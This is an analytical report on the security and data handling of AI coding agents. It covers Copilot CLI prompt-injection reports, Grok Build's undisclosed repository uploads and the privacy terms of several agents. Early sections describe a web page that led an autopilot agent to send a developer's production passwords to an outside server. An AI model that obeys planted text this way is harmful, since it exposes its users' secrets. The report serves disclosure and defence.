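GitHub restricts its Copilot coding agent more tightly than its MCP server. The agent works on an assigned issue in an environment limited to that issue's repository. This limit is built into the product, so users do not have to set it up. Under GitHub's bug bounty rules, a researcher who shows the agent reaching a different repository may qualify for a reward.

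### The Copilot CLI report of October 2026

Copilot CLI is GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported that it had made the agent send a developer's production passwords to an outside server after reading a single web page. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the password file arrived 28 seconds later and that nothing on the screen showed the developer it had left the machine. The agent was in autopilot mode, which lets it work without asking for approval.

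One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Invariant had described its own finding as independent of the model. That is true of the route, because any agent with the same access could send the data the same way, but not of how often the attack succeeds. Copilot CLI users who leave model selection on "Auto" do not choose which model handles their session, and according to Adversa they cannot see which one it is.

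GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, the company told The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. In February 2026, GitHub had also declined a report about Copilot CLI from the security company PromptArmor. It validated those findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk".

GitHub explains some of this reasoning in its published rules, which exclude reports that show only that untrusted text can influence what Copilot produces. The rules for the MCP server are stricter, and a researcher must show the server returning data, or performing an action, that the user's token should not allow. Invariant's demonstration would fail that test, because the token allowed everything the server did. The rules on changes that a user accepts are similar: "Copilot proposes; you decide." A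 report qualifies if Copilot skipped a confirmation that the step normally requires, but autopilot mode normally requires none.

GitHub could still have accepted Adversa's report under the rules, because a prompt injection may qualify if it has a concrete security impact, and stolen production passwords would seem to be one. GitHub has also fixed such a leak before, a prompt injection that could extract private source code and secrets through Copilot Chat (Underhill, 2025, *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*).

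### Whether approval makes the user responsible

GitHub has a reasonable case for placing some responsibility on users. They decide which token to provide, whether to turn on autopilot and which pages the agent should read. GitHub cannot know which transfers a developer wants, and a product that refused to read anything a stranger wrote would be nearly useless for programming.

Someone who decides to read a web page has not agreed to send its author a password file. If a malicious page steals files from a visitor's computer through an ordinary browser, browser makers treat the theft as a security flaw, even though the user chose to visit. The comparison is imperfect, because browser makers can usually fix the particular flaw, whereas nobody knows how to remove prompt injection from language models completely. GitHub may therefore be right that there is no single bug to fix, but that does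 not mean the user agreed to the transfer.

A bug bounty programme determines which reports a company will pay for, but consent depends on what the user understood and accepted. In these cases, the user had not agreed to who would receive the data or for what purpose.

On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made local sandboxing generally available to Copilot users, giving them a stronger safeguard than confirmation prompts. The sandbox can restrict the files, network connections and credentials that the agent's tools and commands may use. Organisations can require it and prevent developers from weakening the policy. A sandbox that denied access to the password file would probably have stopped the transfer in Adversa's test, whatever the web page contained. Sandboxing does not keep permitted files from the model provider, because it restricts the agent's tools and not the model.

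According to GitHub (2026), sandboxing is off by default in the Copilot app, and developers turn it on for each project. Once it is on, if the operating system cannot enforce the sandbox policy, the command stops with an error instead of running unprotected.

Another new feature makes it harder to say that the user decides. On 26 October, GitHub (2026) released assisted permissions for general use in Copilot CLI, the Copilot app and the Visual Studio Code editor. A language model checks each request to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. Requests it classifies as clearly safe go ahead automatically, and the user sees only the rest. This should reduce the number of prompts and leave users more attention for the risky ones. But if the model wrongly approves a harmful request, the user has chosen the mode without making a decision about that transfer. GitHub's rule about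 skipped confirmations does not settle such a case, because the model's classification determines whether a confirmation was required.

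## Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

Developers installed Grok Build from its maker, and in normal operation it copied their repositories to the maker's cloud storage. No outsider was involved, unlike in the GitHub cases, where an outsider's text led an agent to publish private files.

Grok Build is a terminal coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and sources from 2026 also call it SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. Many developers tried the program in July 2026 because it was the easiest way to use xAI's new model, Grok 4.5, according to the newsletter writer Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. Within days, an independent researcher under the pseudonym cereblab published *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), an analysis of what version 0.2.93 sent over the network when used with an ordinary consumer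 login.

### How the test worked

cereblab recorded only their own traffic, on their own machine. The connection between Grok Build and xAI is encrypted, so the researcher routed it through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, and told the machine to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy could then decrypt each request, note its destination and size, save its contents and record whether the server accepted it. Some programs refuse any certificate except their maker's own, which would have blocked this method. Grok Build did not.

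The test repository contained fake secrets and canaries. Each file held a unique marker, so a marker in a captured request showed which file it had come from. Some canaries were in files the agent had been told not to open.

cereblab also measured two kinds of traffic separately. Requests to the model went to one address on an xAI server, and uploads to storage went to another. Without this separation the results would have meant little, because every agent with a remote model has to send it some code. The question was how much left the machine by the other route.

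A company would have had trouble using a firewall to block the uploads without also blocking the model's answers. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to xAI's products, reproduces xAI's network requirements from June 2026. They list the server that received most of the recorded uploads as necessary for the program to work and give its purpose as "Inference proxy, settings".

### What the model received

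When the agent read a file, it sent the contents to the model unchanged. This included a file of fake credentials, whose API key and database password appeared in a captured request of 48,070 bytes. The same text was in a compressed archive of the session, which the program had queued for upload to storage.

Sending a file to the model after the agent has read it is normal. Keeping a second copy in storage goes further, and a careful design would at least have masked the password. However, cereblab cautioned that the test does not rule out a filter that recognises the format of real keys, because the fake values did not look like them.

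In a control run, the researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing. The marker from the forbidden file did not appear in any request to the model, so as far as the traffic shows, the model did what it was told. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) also corrects the popular story that the model disobeyed its user. The Stochastic Parrot is a largely automated news site, so its own tests call for some caution, but readers can check this point against cereblab's account.

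### What went to storage

The largest recorded session used a repository of about 12 GB of random files that the model never read. Five requests to the model totaled about 192 KB. In the same session, Grok Build sent 73 chunks of about 75 MB each to storage, 5.10 GiB in total, and the server accepted every chunk.

| Traffic in the 12 GB session | Bytes | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 196,705 | 192 KB |
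| Large chunks sent to storage | 5,476,083,317 | 5.10 GiB |

The second figure is about 27,800 times the first (5,476,083,317 / 196,705). cereblab stopped the recording while chunks were still uploading, so the final ratio would have been higher, and the recording does not show that a 12 GB upload would have finished.

The ratio shows that the files cannot have travelled through the model, because 192 KB of model traffic cannot hold 5 GiB of random data. News reports often describe it instead as the amount uploaded compared with the amount the task needed, but the 192 KB does not measure what a coding task needs, since the model read none of the files. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* describes the ratio this way and puts it at about 26,000, apparently because it started from rounded figures. The ratio also depends on the size of the repository.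 In a later run on a repository of 47 files, the whole upload was 152,102 bytes, less than the model traffic in the 12 GB session.

The session also reached the free account's usage limit. The model service began refusing requests, but the storage service kept accepting files. Of the 83 successful storage requests, 76 came at or after the first "too many requests" reply, so the program was uploading the repository even when the user could not use the model.

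### The file the agent was told not to open

cereblab could not tell from the volume of data alone which files had been uploaded. In an earlier run on a real software project, it had found a list of files that Grok Build had prepared for upload. The list included a planted file that the agent had never opened, and the accompanying data gave each file a destination in a Google Cloud storage bucket named "grok-code-session-traces". The account reached its usage limit before the files' contents were sent, so this run showed only that the program was preparing to upload them.

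cereblab then upgraded to a paid account and ran the test again on the same project, telling the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. This time the proxy captured a Git bundle on its way to storage. A bundle is a single file that packs up a repository so that Git can rebuild it elsewhere. The researcher rebuilt the repository from the captured copy, opened the forbidden file and found its marker intact. All four commits of the project's history were there too. A repeat on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

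The history can also include passwords that a developer has since deleted, many of which, judging by GitGuardian's retests, would still work.

The instruction not to read files had no effect on the upload because it was addressed to the model, and a separate part of the program did the uploading. A permission rule blocking the agent's file-reading tool would presumably have failed too, although cereblab tested only an instruction in the prompt. Such rules limit what the agent can do with its tools, and the rest of the program obeys them only if the vendor builds it to.

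The user's position on consent is unusually clear in this test because the request was only to reply "OK" and open no files. If the user had asked the agent to fix a failing test, people could disagree about which files the request covered.

### What wire capture can prove

cereblab's first conclusion was wrong, and the published analysis says so. The researcher had initially watched the network use of a single process and seen less than 1 MB leave the machine. From this they concluded that the large uploads failed and that the program then deleted the archives locally. In fact a separate process handled the uploads, and some of the data went directly to Google's servers without touching xAI's. The monitoring tool could have been working perfectly and still missed several gigabytes.

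Grok Build queued its archives in a local folder, which emptied after each run. The empty folder also did not prove that the archives had been uploaded, because the folder would empty even if the program had stopped trying to upload them. cereblab therefore based the final claim only on requests that the proxy had recorded and the server had accepted.

Wire capture avoids both mistakes because it observes the data in transit instead of relying on the vendor's description or the program's own logs. Testers can then search the captured upload for a canary to check what it contained. Other people can repeat the test. cereblab published a digital fingerprint of the program, and a user called wetlink reported on cereblab's page that a second machine with the identical version had logged 339 queued repository archives from four repositories. Those entries show that the program had prepared archives,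 but they don't show whether the transfers finished. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* also mentions two users who believed, after checking their logs, that private repositories had left their machines.

Failing to find a canary is much weaker evidence than finding one. The program may have sent nothing, but it may also have compressed the file, encrypted it a second time, bypassed the proxy or waited until the recording ended. Git compresses the files inside a bundle, so a plain text search of cereblab's captured bundle could easily have missed the marker that the researcher found after rebuilding the repository.

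cereblab tested repositories from 64 MB upwards and saw the program change its upload method for larger ones, but saved only the log of the 12 GB session from these tests. The figures for the smaller repositories are therefore supported only by the researcher's account. The main claim has much stronger evidence in the two saved bundles and the log of the 12 GB session.

### How other coding agents compared

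cereblab ran a similar comparison on three rivals. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none when idle, but it reached a usage limit before it could finish a realistic task, so its result is incomplete.

In October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot tested newer versions of the same three agents, running each three times. It planted canaries in four places and found none in the traffic. To partly address the compression problem, it also searched for the signature that marks the start of a Git bundle, and did not find it. The only large upload outside the model traffic was about 400 KB of performance measurements from Codex, which contained no file contents.

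These results make Grok Build look like an exception. Nine runs with one prompt on one machine are not enough to rule out whole-repository uploads by the other agents in general, and an AI model judged the results. But cereblab found Grok Build's upload on two ordinary repositories without having to search for unusual conditions, so a similar test should have detected another agent that did the same by default.

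### The "Improve the model" setting

A consumer who wanted to keep code private would probably have looked for the "Improve the model" setting in the account's data controls. cereblab turned that setting off before the run that produced the first bundle, but Grok Build still uploaded the repository to storage.

When Grok Build starts, it fetches its settings from xAI's server. With "Improve the model" off, those settings still enabled uploads and set a limit of 1 GiB per file. An upload system with a size limit and its own server settings is hard to explain as an unnoticed bug, but this does not show that anyone at xAI had thought through how developers would react.

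The setting's name refers to training, and it may have worked as named, but nobody outside xAI can tell. Cereblab found no description of the repository upload in the installation script or the quick-start guide, and no other obvious control, but did not search all of xAI's documentation. A user who had seen only the script and the guide would have had little reason to think that the upload existed or that it needed a separate opt-out.

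xAI's consumer policy did disclose, in broad terms, that the company might use data to improve its models. That gives a purpose of sorts, but it does not tell a developer that the data includes every tracked file and the project's full history. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* goes further and attributes to xAI a marketing claim that nothing from the codebase left the machine during a session. If xAI did make that claim, it was wrong even without the storage uploads, because the remote model could not work on code it never received.

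### The server switch

On 13 July, the same copy of version 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories. cereblab tested it six more times and recorded no storage requests. xAI's server was now sending a new setting that disabled codebase uploads, and the setting for session traces had changed from true to false. The Hacker News reports that the developer Peter Dedene saw the same new setting on his account, so the change was not limited to the researcher who had complained.

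It is sensible for a vendor to have a remote switch for emergencies. This one stopped the uploads within hours for people who might have taken weeks to install an update. But the vendor can turn uploads back on just as quickly, and can switch them on or off without telling users. xAI did not say whether the shutoff was permanent or covered every account. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, inactive because of the server's setting.

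A test result can also stop being valid when the server's settings change. Someone who first tested version 0.2.93 on 14 July would have found no upload and might have accused cereblab of making it up. Staying on one version would have protected users of postmark-mcp, but it does not keep a program's behaviour the same if the program loads settings from a server each time it starts. An auditor has to record the server's settings along with the program's version, and repeat the test later.

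### What xAI said

xAI answered on the social network X, which it also owns, and did not publish a security advisory. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese report, has the fullest account of its first statement, from 13 July. The company said that it never retained trace or code data from teams with zero data retention, and that use through an API key respected the same arrangement. Anyone else could type the command /privacy to turn retention off, which would also delete data already synced. xAI added that it cared deeply about privacy and respected its customers' choices.

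Musk also promised that, "as a precautionary measure", all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In another post, which Gergely quotes, he said that retaining "some amount of data" helped with debugging and that the company would appreciate users' permission, "but your privacy settings are always respected".

On 15 July the company released Grok Build's source code and gave a longer account of its data retention. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes this account. The company said that during the early beta it had retained data by default for users without zero data retention. It said it had turned this default off for everyone from 12 July and was deleting all the coding data it had retained. It also said of the earlier period, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." It argued that Grok Build now did more to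 protect privacy than other major coding products, and added that people could run the released code with their own model.

The statement supports cereblab on one important point, which is whether xAI kept the repositories. A recording of network traffic ends when the server accepts a file, so on its own it cannot show that anyone kept the file. But xAI admitted that it retained coding data by default, so the repositories very likely stayed in storage for at least some time.

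Musk's explanation about debugging is plausible. Grok Build's logs refer to archives of the codebase from before and after each turn, and engineers could compare the two to see what the agent had changed. These pairs would also be useful for training a coding model. But neither purpose obviously requires the full Git history, and xAI has not explained in its published statements why the program collected it.

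### Which settings the two sides may mean

xAI's claim that it respected the choice to disable uploads seems to contradict cereblab's test with "Improve the model" turned off. Both can be true, because Grok Build had several controls and they governed different things.

The user wetlink tested some of the less visible settings. An entry in the program's local configuration file blocked the whole-repository upload, even when wetlink set other options to force it on. Two telemetry entries turned off the separate upload of session archives. wetlink first reported that those two did nothing, then withdrew the claim after finding that other settings on the test machine had overridden them. The configuration guide that came with Grok Build included both telemetry entries. Local settings took priority over the server's.

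| Control | What it governs | Effect on the whole-repository upload |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to read files | What the model opens | None |
| "Improve the model" turned off | Training use | None |
| /privacy command | Retention by xAI | None, according to cereblab |
| Local configuration entry for codebase uploads | The upload itself | Stopped it in wetlink's tests |
| xAI's server setting | The upload itself | Stopped it in cereblab's six retests |
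| Zero data retention | Retention by xAI | Not covered by these tests |

So xAI may have meant the local configuration entries, which did stop uploads in wetlink's tests. CyberInsider reads the statement roughly this way, as referring to users who had disabled uploads through the program itself. If so, the statement may well be accurate, but it applies only to the few people who knew which entry to change. Most users who cared about privacy would have tried "Improve the model" first, and xAI's statement gives them no reason to think this counted as disabling uploads.

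Musk's broader claim that xAI always respected privacy settings is harder to defend. xAI named its most prominent privacy control, "Improve the model", after one use of the data and then stored the data for another, so it should have expected people to misunderstand the setting. Musk could argue that the setting was only ever about training, and that xAI did not train on code from people who had turned it off, which may be true.

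The /privacy command has the same weakness. cereblab monitored network traffic and found that the command changes a retention setting on xAI's side but "does not change what leaves your machine," as quoted in Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* Arize adds that session traces continued to upload in full while the setting was on. This is hard to reconcile with the six retests that recorded no storage requests, unless cereblab ran the two sets of tests under different server settings. Reports disagree about whether the command covers one session or the whole account, but they agree that the server setting stopped the repository uploads and /privacy did not.

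cereblab objected to xAI's recommending the command at all. According to CBINEWS, the researcher argued that developers should not have to opt out to keep their code off someone else's server, and that uploading should be off by default. xAI did turn default retention off, which goes part of the way.

### The released source code

The source release lets outsiders read what the program is supposed to do. Willison found remnants of the code for uploading to Google Cloud. The function that would upload the session's state now always returns an upload-unavailable error. The Stochastic Parrot later searched a copy of the source and found no mention of Git bundles or of the server setting that had disabled codebase uploads.

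Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) warns that xAI could in theory turn the upload back on without updating the program. That was true of version 0.2.99, in which a server setting kept the upload code from running, but not of the function Willison describes, which always returns an error and would have to be rewritten before it could upload anything. An update could still restore the upload, and wetlink noted that Grok Build installs updates automatically.

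The release has other limits as evidence. xAI published it as a single commit, so outsiders cannot see when the upload code was added, who changed it or what it looked like in version 0.2.93. Musk had said that the company would publish the code after a security audit, but it did so within about a day. The engineer Elliot Arledge found that the test suite did not compile with Rust's standard build tool, apparently because xAI uses a different one internally. These limits don't suggest bad faith, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the program xAI distributes comes from the published code. Capturing the distributed program's network traffic is still a more direct way to check what it sends.

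xAI's documentation has improved since the disclosure. On 28 July, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), the company added a section on Grok Build's privacy controls to its security pages. SpaceXSI's *Security*, last updated on 10 October 2026, describes a screen that asks users to let the company retain data to improve the product and the model, with a setting to change their choice later. This is a real request for consent, with a recipient and a purpose. It gives no retention period for Grok Build, though, and like the /privacy command it concerns what xAI keeps. The page does not tell users which files the program may send in the first place.

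### What remains unknown

The recordings show that repositories left the machine and that xAI's server accepted them. They cannot show:

- whether xAI trained a model on any of the code
- whether its staff or anyone else opened the files
- how long the files stayed in storage
- whether xAI has deleted them, including any backups

cereblab said plainly that the test did not prove training use. xAI has not published the number of users affected or a list of the versions that uploaded repositories, so the scale of the collection is unknown as well.

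One user reported that running Grok Build in a home directory had uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". SSH keys are files used to log in to other computers. Willison and several news outlets repeated the claim, but none published a capture that supports it. A Git bundle contains only files that have been committed to the repository, and few people commit their photos or their password manager database. But wetlink's logs included a session whose repository path was a home directory, and they contained references to ordinary compressed archives, which can hold any file. cereblab did not test whether the program also took files that Git had been told to ignore. The user's report could therefore be true, but it is unconfirmed, and Gergely's statement that Grok Build uploaded every file it could find goes beyond the evidence.

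The promised deletion is also unconfirmed. xAI's statement of 15 July was ambiguous, since it referred to "all retained data deleted" but said a few lines later that the company was still deleting it. In July, TNW reported that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion, and Axios listed customers' inability to verify it as an open question, although its headline said the company "wipes" the data. xAI's October security page does not mention the old uploads. An auditor would need access to the storage bucket, its backups and the records of who had copied files from it. Remote attestation, which can prove what software a server is running, would not show that earlier copies are gone.

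The case appears in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories* classifies it as an incident in which the harm had already happened. An AI system wrote the entry from press reports, so the classification is not the finding of an official inquiry, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its views.

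Users cannot verify that xAI deleted their data. The Hacker News advises anyone who ran the affected program to replace every credential that the agent read or that appears in a tracked file or the Git history. Replacing these credentials protects the accounts even if xAI kept copies, but it does not protect proprietary source code.

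## What the privacy settings of the main coding agents promise

Turning off Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting did not stop its repository upload, because the setting covered only training. Other coding agents have privacy settings with similar names and similar limits. In July 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, compared the published terms of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. The comparison is a useful starting point, but some of its claims are out of date and others apply to only part of a product.

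The five privacy settings mostly govern what the provider may do with files after the agent has sent them to the model. None of them stops the agent from sending the files it reads.

### Personal plans

The table gives the terms for individual subscribers. They come from the documentation of Anthropic, GitHub and SpaceXSI, from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and from Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

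| Agent | Training by default | Retention with the privacy setting on | Training use with the privacy setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User chooses | 30 days instead of five years | None |
| Codex | Yes | No change stated | None from new conversations, but full environments have a separate setting |
| Cursor | Yes, according to Arize | Model providers store nothing, with exceptions; Cursor may keep an index | None by Cursor |
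| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | No change stated | None |
| Grok Build | User is asked | Code not retained | Not stated separately |

Codex has the easiest setting to misunderstand. Opting out of training through ChatGPT's settings or OpenAI's privacy portal does not affect a separate Codex control for training on "full environments", though someone who opted out in ChatGPT would reasonably assume that the choice covered everything. In the cloud version of Codex, a user creates an environment by selecting a repository, so this control could cover much more code than one conversation.

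Feedback can also override the opt-out. If a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared through its Claude Code satisfaction survey for up to six months but says it cannot train on them.

Arize's table lists Claude Code and Codex as sending only what the task needs. This is fair for local sessions, but the cloud versions of both agents work on a copy of the whole repository. Arize gives Copilot the same rating, although GitHub's list of the data it may collect includes file names, repository structure and navigation patterns.

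### Business plans

Business customers get stronger promises, usually in a contract.

| Agent | Training | Usual retention | Zero data retention (ZDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days | Qualified Enterprise accounts, on request |
| Codex | Only if the customer opts in | Cloud tasks follow the workspace's policy | Available for the terminal and editor versions on Enterprise |
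| Cursor | None with Privacy Mode on | Same as personal plans | Through Cursor's agreements with model providers |
| GitHub Copilot | Not without the customer's authorisation | None for prompts in the editor; 28 days elsewhere, before a change planned for September 2026 | No separate option listed |
| Grok Build | Only with explicit permission | 30 days for API requests | A team administrator can turn it on |

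The Codex entries come partly from OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, a guide for companies. The Copilot retention periods come from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, which also keeps Copilot usage data for two years.

According to Hyrax's *Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen*, GitHub planned to keep Copilot chats from its website and mobile app for the life of the account, starting on 28 September 2026. GitHub has since launched the combined cloud service that prompted the change. Hyrax, a software vendor, wrote this before the change was due, so companies that relied on the 28-day retention limit may want to check their current terms.

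These protections depend on which account the developer uses. If an employee signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, the employer's zero-data-retention arrangement does not cover the session, though administrators can restrict logins to the company's organisation. Similarly, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using a personal plan on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

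### GitHub's new training default

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train AI models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change took effect on 24 April. Interaction data includes users' prompts, the code around the cursor, the suggestions they accept or edit, and the comments and documentation they write. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Students and teachers are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

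GitHub says that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", and that it chose those words deliberately. Code in a private repository stays out of training if the developer never uses Copilot on it. Once the developer opens the repository with Copilot, GitHub may train on the parts that Copilot processes.

GitHub's main reason for the change is that real use provides better training data. It had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees and reported that users accepted more of the resulting suggestions in several programming languages, but it gave no figures. GitHub also said the change followed established industry practice. This is broadly true of Codex and Cursor, but it is weak evidence that users agree to the change.

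In GitHub's favour, it gave a month's notice, kept existing opt-outs from data collection for product improvement, and lets people opt out without losing features. The setting's name, "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training", is clearer than "Improve the model".

The objection is that an opt-out counts silence as agreement. GitHub cannot tell from its settings whether a user who didn't opt out read the announcement and was happy to contribute, or never saw it. An opt-in would include only users who chose to contribute, though it would presumably bring in much less data.

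Withdrawal is also incomplete. GitHub says in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it stops collecting data "from that point forward" once a user opts out. It may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, but says that opt-outs apply to them too. For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub lists AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not depend on consent.

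### Cursor's index of the codebase

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, documents that it can upload an entire codebase if the user chooses to index the project. It sends the code in small chunks to its server, which turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Cursor says it then discards the text but may store the embeddings, file names and hashes (short fingerprints of the content).

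According to an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Cursor computes an embedding of the user's question, searches the index for the closest matches, and sends the matching file paths and line numbers back to the user's machine. The editor then reads those lines locally and uploads them again for the model. If a developer asks why an invoice test is failing, this search can turn up a tax calculation in a file that nobody mentioned.

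The agent needs only a few files to fix that test, but Cursor has already uploaded all the indexed ones. Arize calls this "a feature, not a security incident", and Cursor does compare well with Grok Build because it documents the upload, the user can decline it, and the index helps the agent find code. Still, the word "index" does not suggest an upload, so users who have not read the explanation may not know what they accepted.

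With Privacy Mode on, Cursor will not train on the customer's data or keep the raw code permanently, but the setting does not turn off indexing. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions, and some of the companies that run models for it may temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve their performance. Requests still go through Cursor's server when customers supply their own API key, because the server assembles the final prompt.

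Sources disagree about how much the stored embeddings reveal. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department, tells staff that nobody can reverse them to recover the original content. Willison was less comfortable and pointed to the paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Defra's assurance looks too strong. Nobody in these accounts tested Cursor's own index, but a company with very sensitive code should not treat it as harmless metadata.

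### Who can get zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is mostly for organisations. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code to qualified Enterprise accounts and must enable it separately for each organisation, including new ones under the same account. If a company uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, that platform's retention policy applies instead. OpenAI customers need prior approval and can then apply ZDR to a whole organisation or to selected projects.

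xAI is more permissive than Arize's summary suggests. Team administrators can now turn ZDR on themselves where the option is available, after deleting any stored files. The company nevertheless advises most customers against it because of the features they would lose.

Individual subscribers cannot normally get zero data retention (ZDR) from the model providers. Arize concludes that ZDR is "not for you" if you have a personal subscription. Cursor is a partial exception, because an individual who turns on Privacy Mode benefits from Cursor's ZDR agreements with model providers. However, the user is not a party to those agreements, and Cursor labels some models as falling outside them.

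### What ZDR leaves out

Some features cannot work unless the provider stores data. A batch service, for example, has to hold requests until it processes them. xAI blocks such features for ZDR teams, and Anthropic disables several in Claude Code. OpenAI leaves more to the customer, warning that ineligible features may store data even when ZDR is on. A developer who uses a file-storage feature in a ZDR project could therefore leave files on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them.

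OpenAI requests eligible for zero data retention (ZDR) can still leave temporary data. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, to avoid repeating work. It also stores the response to a background task for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. OpenAI's ZDR, like Anthropic's, does not cover data sent to outside MCP servers.

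Abuse monitoring is a larger exception. Anthropic keeps any flagged sessions, along with the scores from its safety classifiers, the automated systems that assess content for misuse. According to Arize, it keeps the scores for seven years. Cursor's Privacy Mode has a similar exception: model providers may store prompts that trigger their abuse detectors. The law can also require retention. For example, even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material.

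The exceptions are wider for the newest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention by default for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models, on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* tells ZDR customers on its API to turn on retention for the relevant workspace unless they have special authorisation. Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary ZDR while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

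OpenAI used the contrast to promote its own approach. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI staff would learn the type and severity of a problem but would not see the prompts.

The two companies' promises are more similar than they appear, because OpenAI's API terms also let it make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers, after written notice. Under one version of this exception, OpenAI keeps encrypted content and bars human review unless the law requires it. Under another, for severe risks, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. A company that chose either provider for its ZDR should check whether it covers the next model the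 company wants to use.

### One prompt under three arrangements

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on 1 December 2026 to fix a failing test. The agent sends the request, the test's output and a source file that happens to contain a customer's name. Anthropic's terms would apply as follows.

| | Pro plan, training on | Pro plan, training off | Enterprise with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| File goes to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
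| Anthropic normally keeps it until | December 2031 | 31 December 2026 | The response is returned |
| Anthropic may train on it | Yes | No | No |
| Plaintext copy on the developer's machine | 30 days by default | 30 days by default | 30 days by default |

The customer's name leaves the machine in every case in the table. Turning off training has a large effect on data retention, which a user might not expect from a setting about improving models.

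Exceptions can reverse this order. If Anthropic flags the ZDR session for a policy violation, it may keep the content until December 2028, almost two years longer than it would normally keep the prompt of a Pro user with training off. The Enterprise customer must accept at least 30 days' retention if it chooses Fable 5.2 without special authorisation.

Claude Code saves a local copy of the session so that the developer can resume it. The developer can shorten the retention period or delete the copy. Until the copy is deleted, another program with access to the account's files could read the customer's name in it, regardless of what Anthropic has promised about its servers.

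### What users can delete

In January 2026, *The Coding Agent Data Deal* reported that no major coding agent let consumers delete individual transcripts from the provider's servers. Its example was a user who asks Claude Code to build a note-taking app and forgets that the folder contains a medical record. A user who noticed the mistake could either delete the whole account or turn training off and wait for the retention period to end.

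The one exception in Anthropic's current documentation is that users can delete individual sessions of Claude Code on the web, which permanently removes the session's event data. Deleting a terminal session's transcript from their own machine does not remove Anthropic's copy. Anthropic's data usage page does not state whether turning training off shortens the five-year retention period for sessions Anthropic already holds, so those sessions may remain after 30 days.

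For the other agents, the options are similarly limited:

- **Codex:** opting out applies to new conversations, so it does not withdraw earlier ones from training.
- **GitHub Copilot:** users can request deletion of their personal data by email, which is slower and less precise than deleting one session.
- **Cursor:** the privacy overview says cached files are temporary, but does not explain how to remove a stored index.
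- **Grok Build:** xAI said in July that the /privacy command would delete code already synced.

Even people who like these products and trust their makers therefore have strong reasons to opt out early. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, written by an enthusiast, recommends doing so to almost everyone.

### What an outsider can check

Arize rates each agent's overall verifiability, giving Cursor and Copilot a "No" and the rest a "Partly". A single rating doesn't show that one of a product's promises may be easy to test and another impossible.

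| Promise | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| A local agent sends only the files it needs | Network traffic; for Codex, also the client's published source code |
| Cursor uploads code only if the user chooses indexing | Network traffic, if the tester can decrypt it |
| Cursor discards the uploaded text after indexing | Not at all |
| ZDR disables features that need storage | The client, where the feature should return an error |
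| A provider stores nothing, or deletes data after 30 days | Not at all |
| A provider or its affiliates do not train on the data | Not at all |
| Cursor's model providers keep nothing under Privacy Mode | Not at all |
| Deleting a web session removes it from the provider's servers | The client shows that the session has gone from the list, but not whether copies remain |

Promises in the "Not at all" group can't be checked without access to the provider's systems, which a large customer might obtain through a contractual audit. This group includes most of the promises about retention and training, which are the ones the privacy settings control.

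xAI offers a small improvement for API customers. Every response includes a header, a line of technical information, that states whether ZDR is on. A company can have its software check the header and stop sending code if the value is "false". This would catch a developer using the wrong team's key or an administrator turning ZDR off by mistake. The header is still xAI's own report of the setting, so it cannot show that the servers stored nothing.

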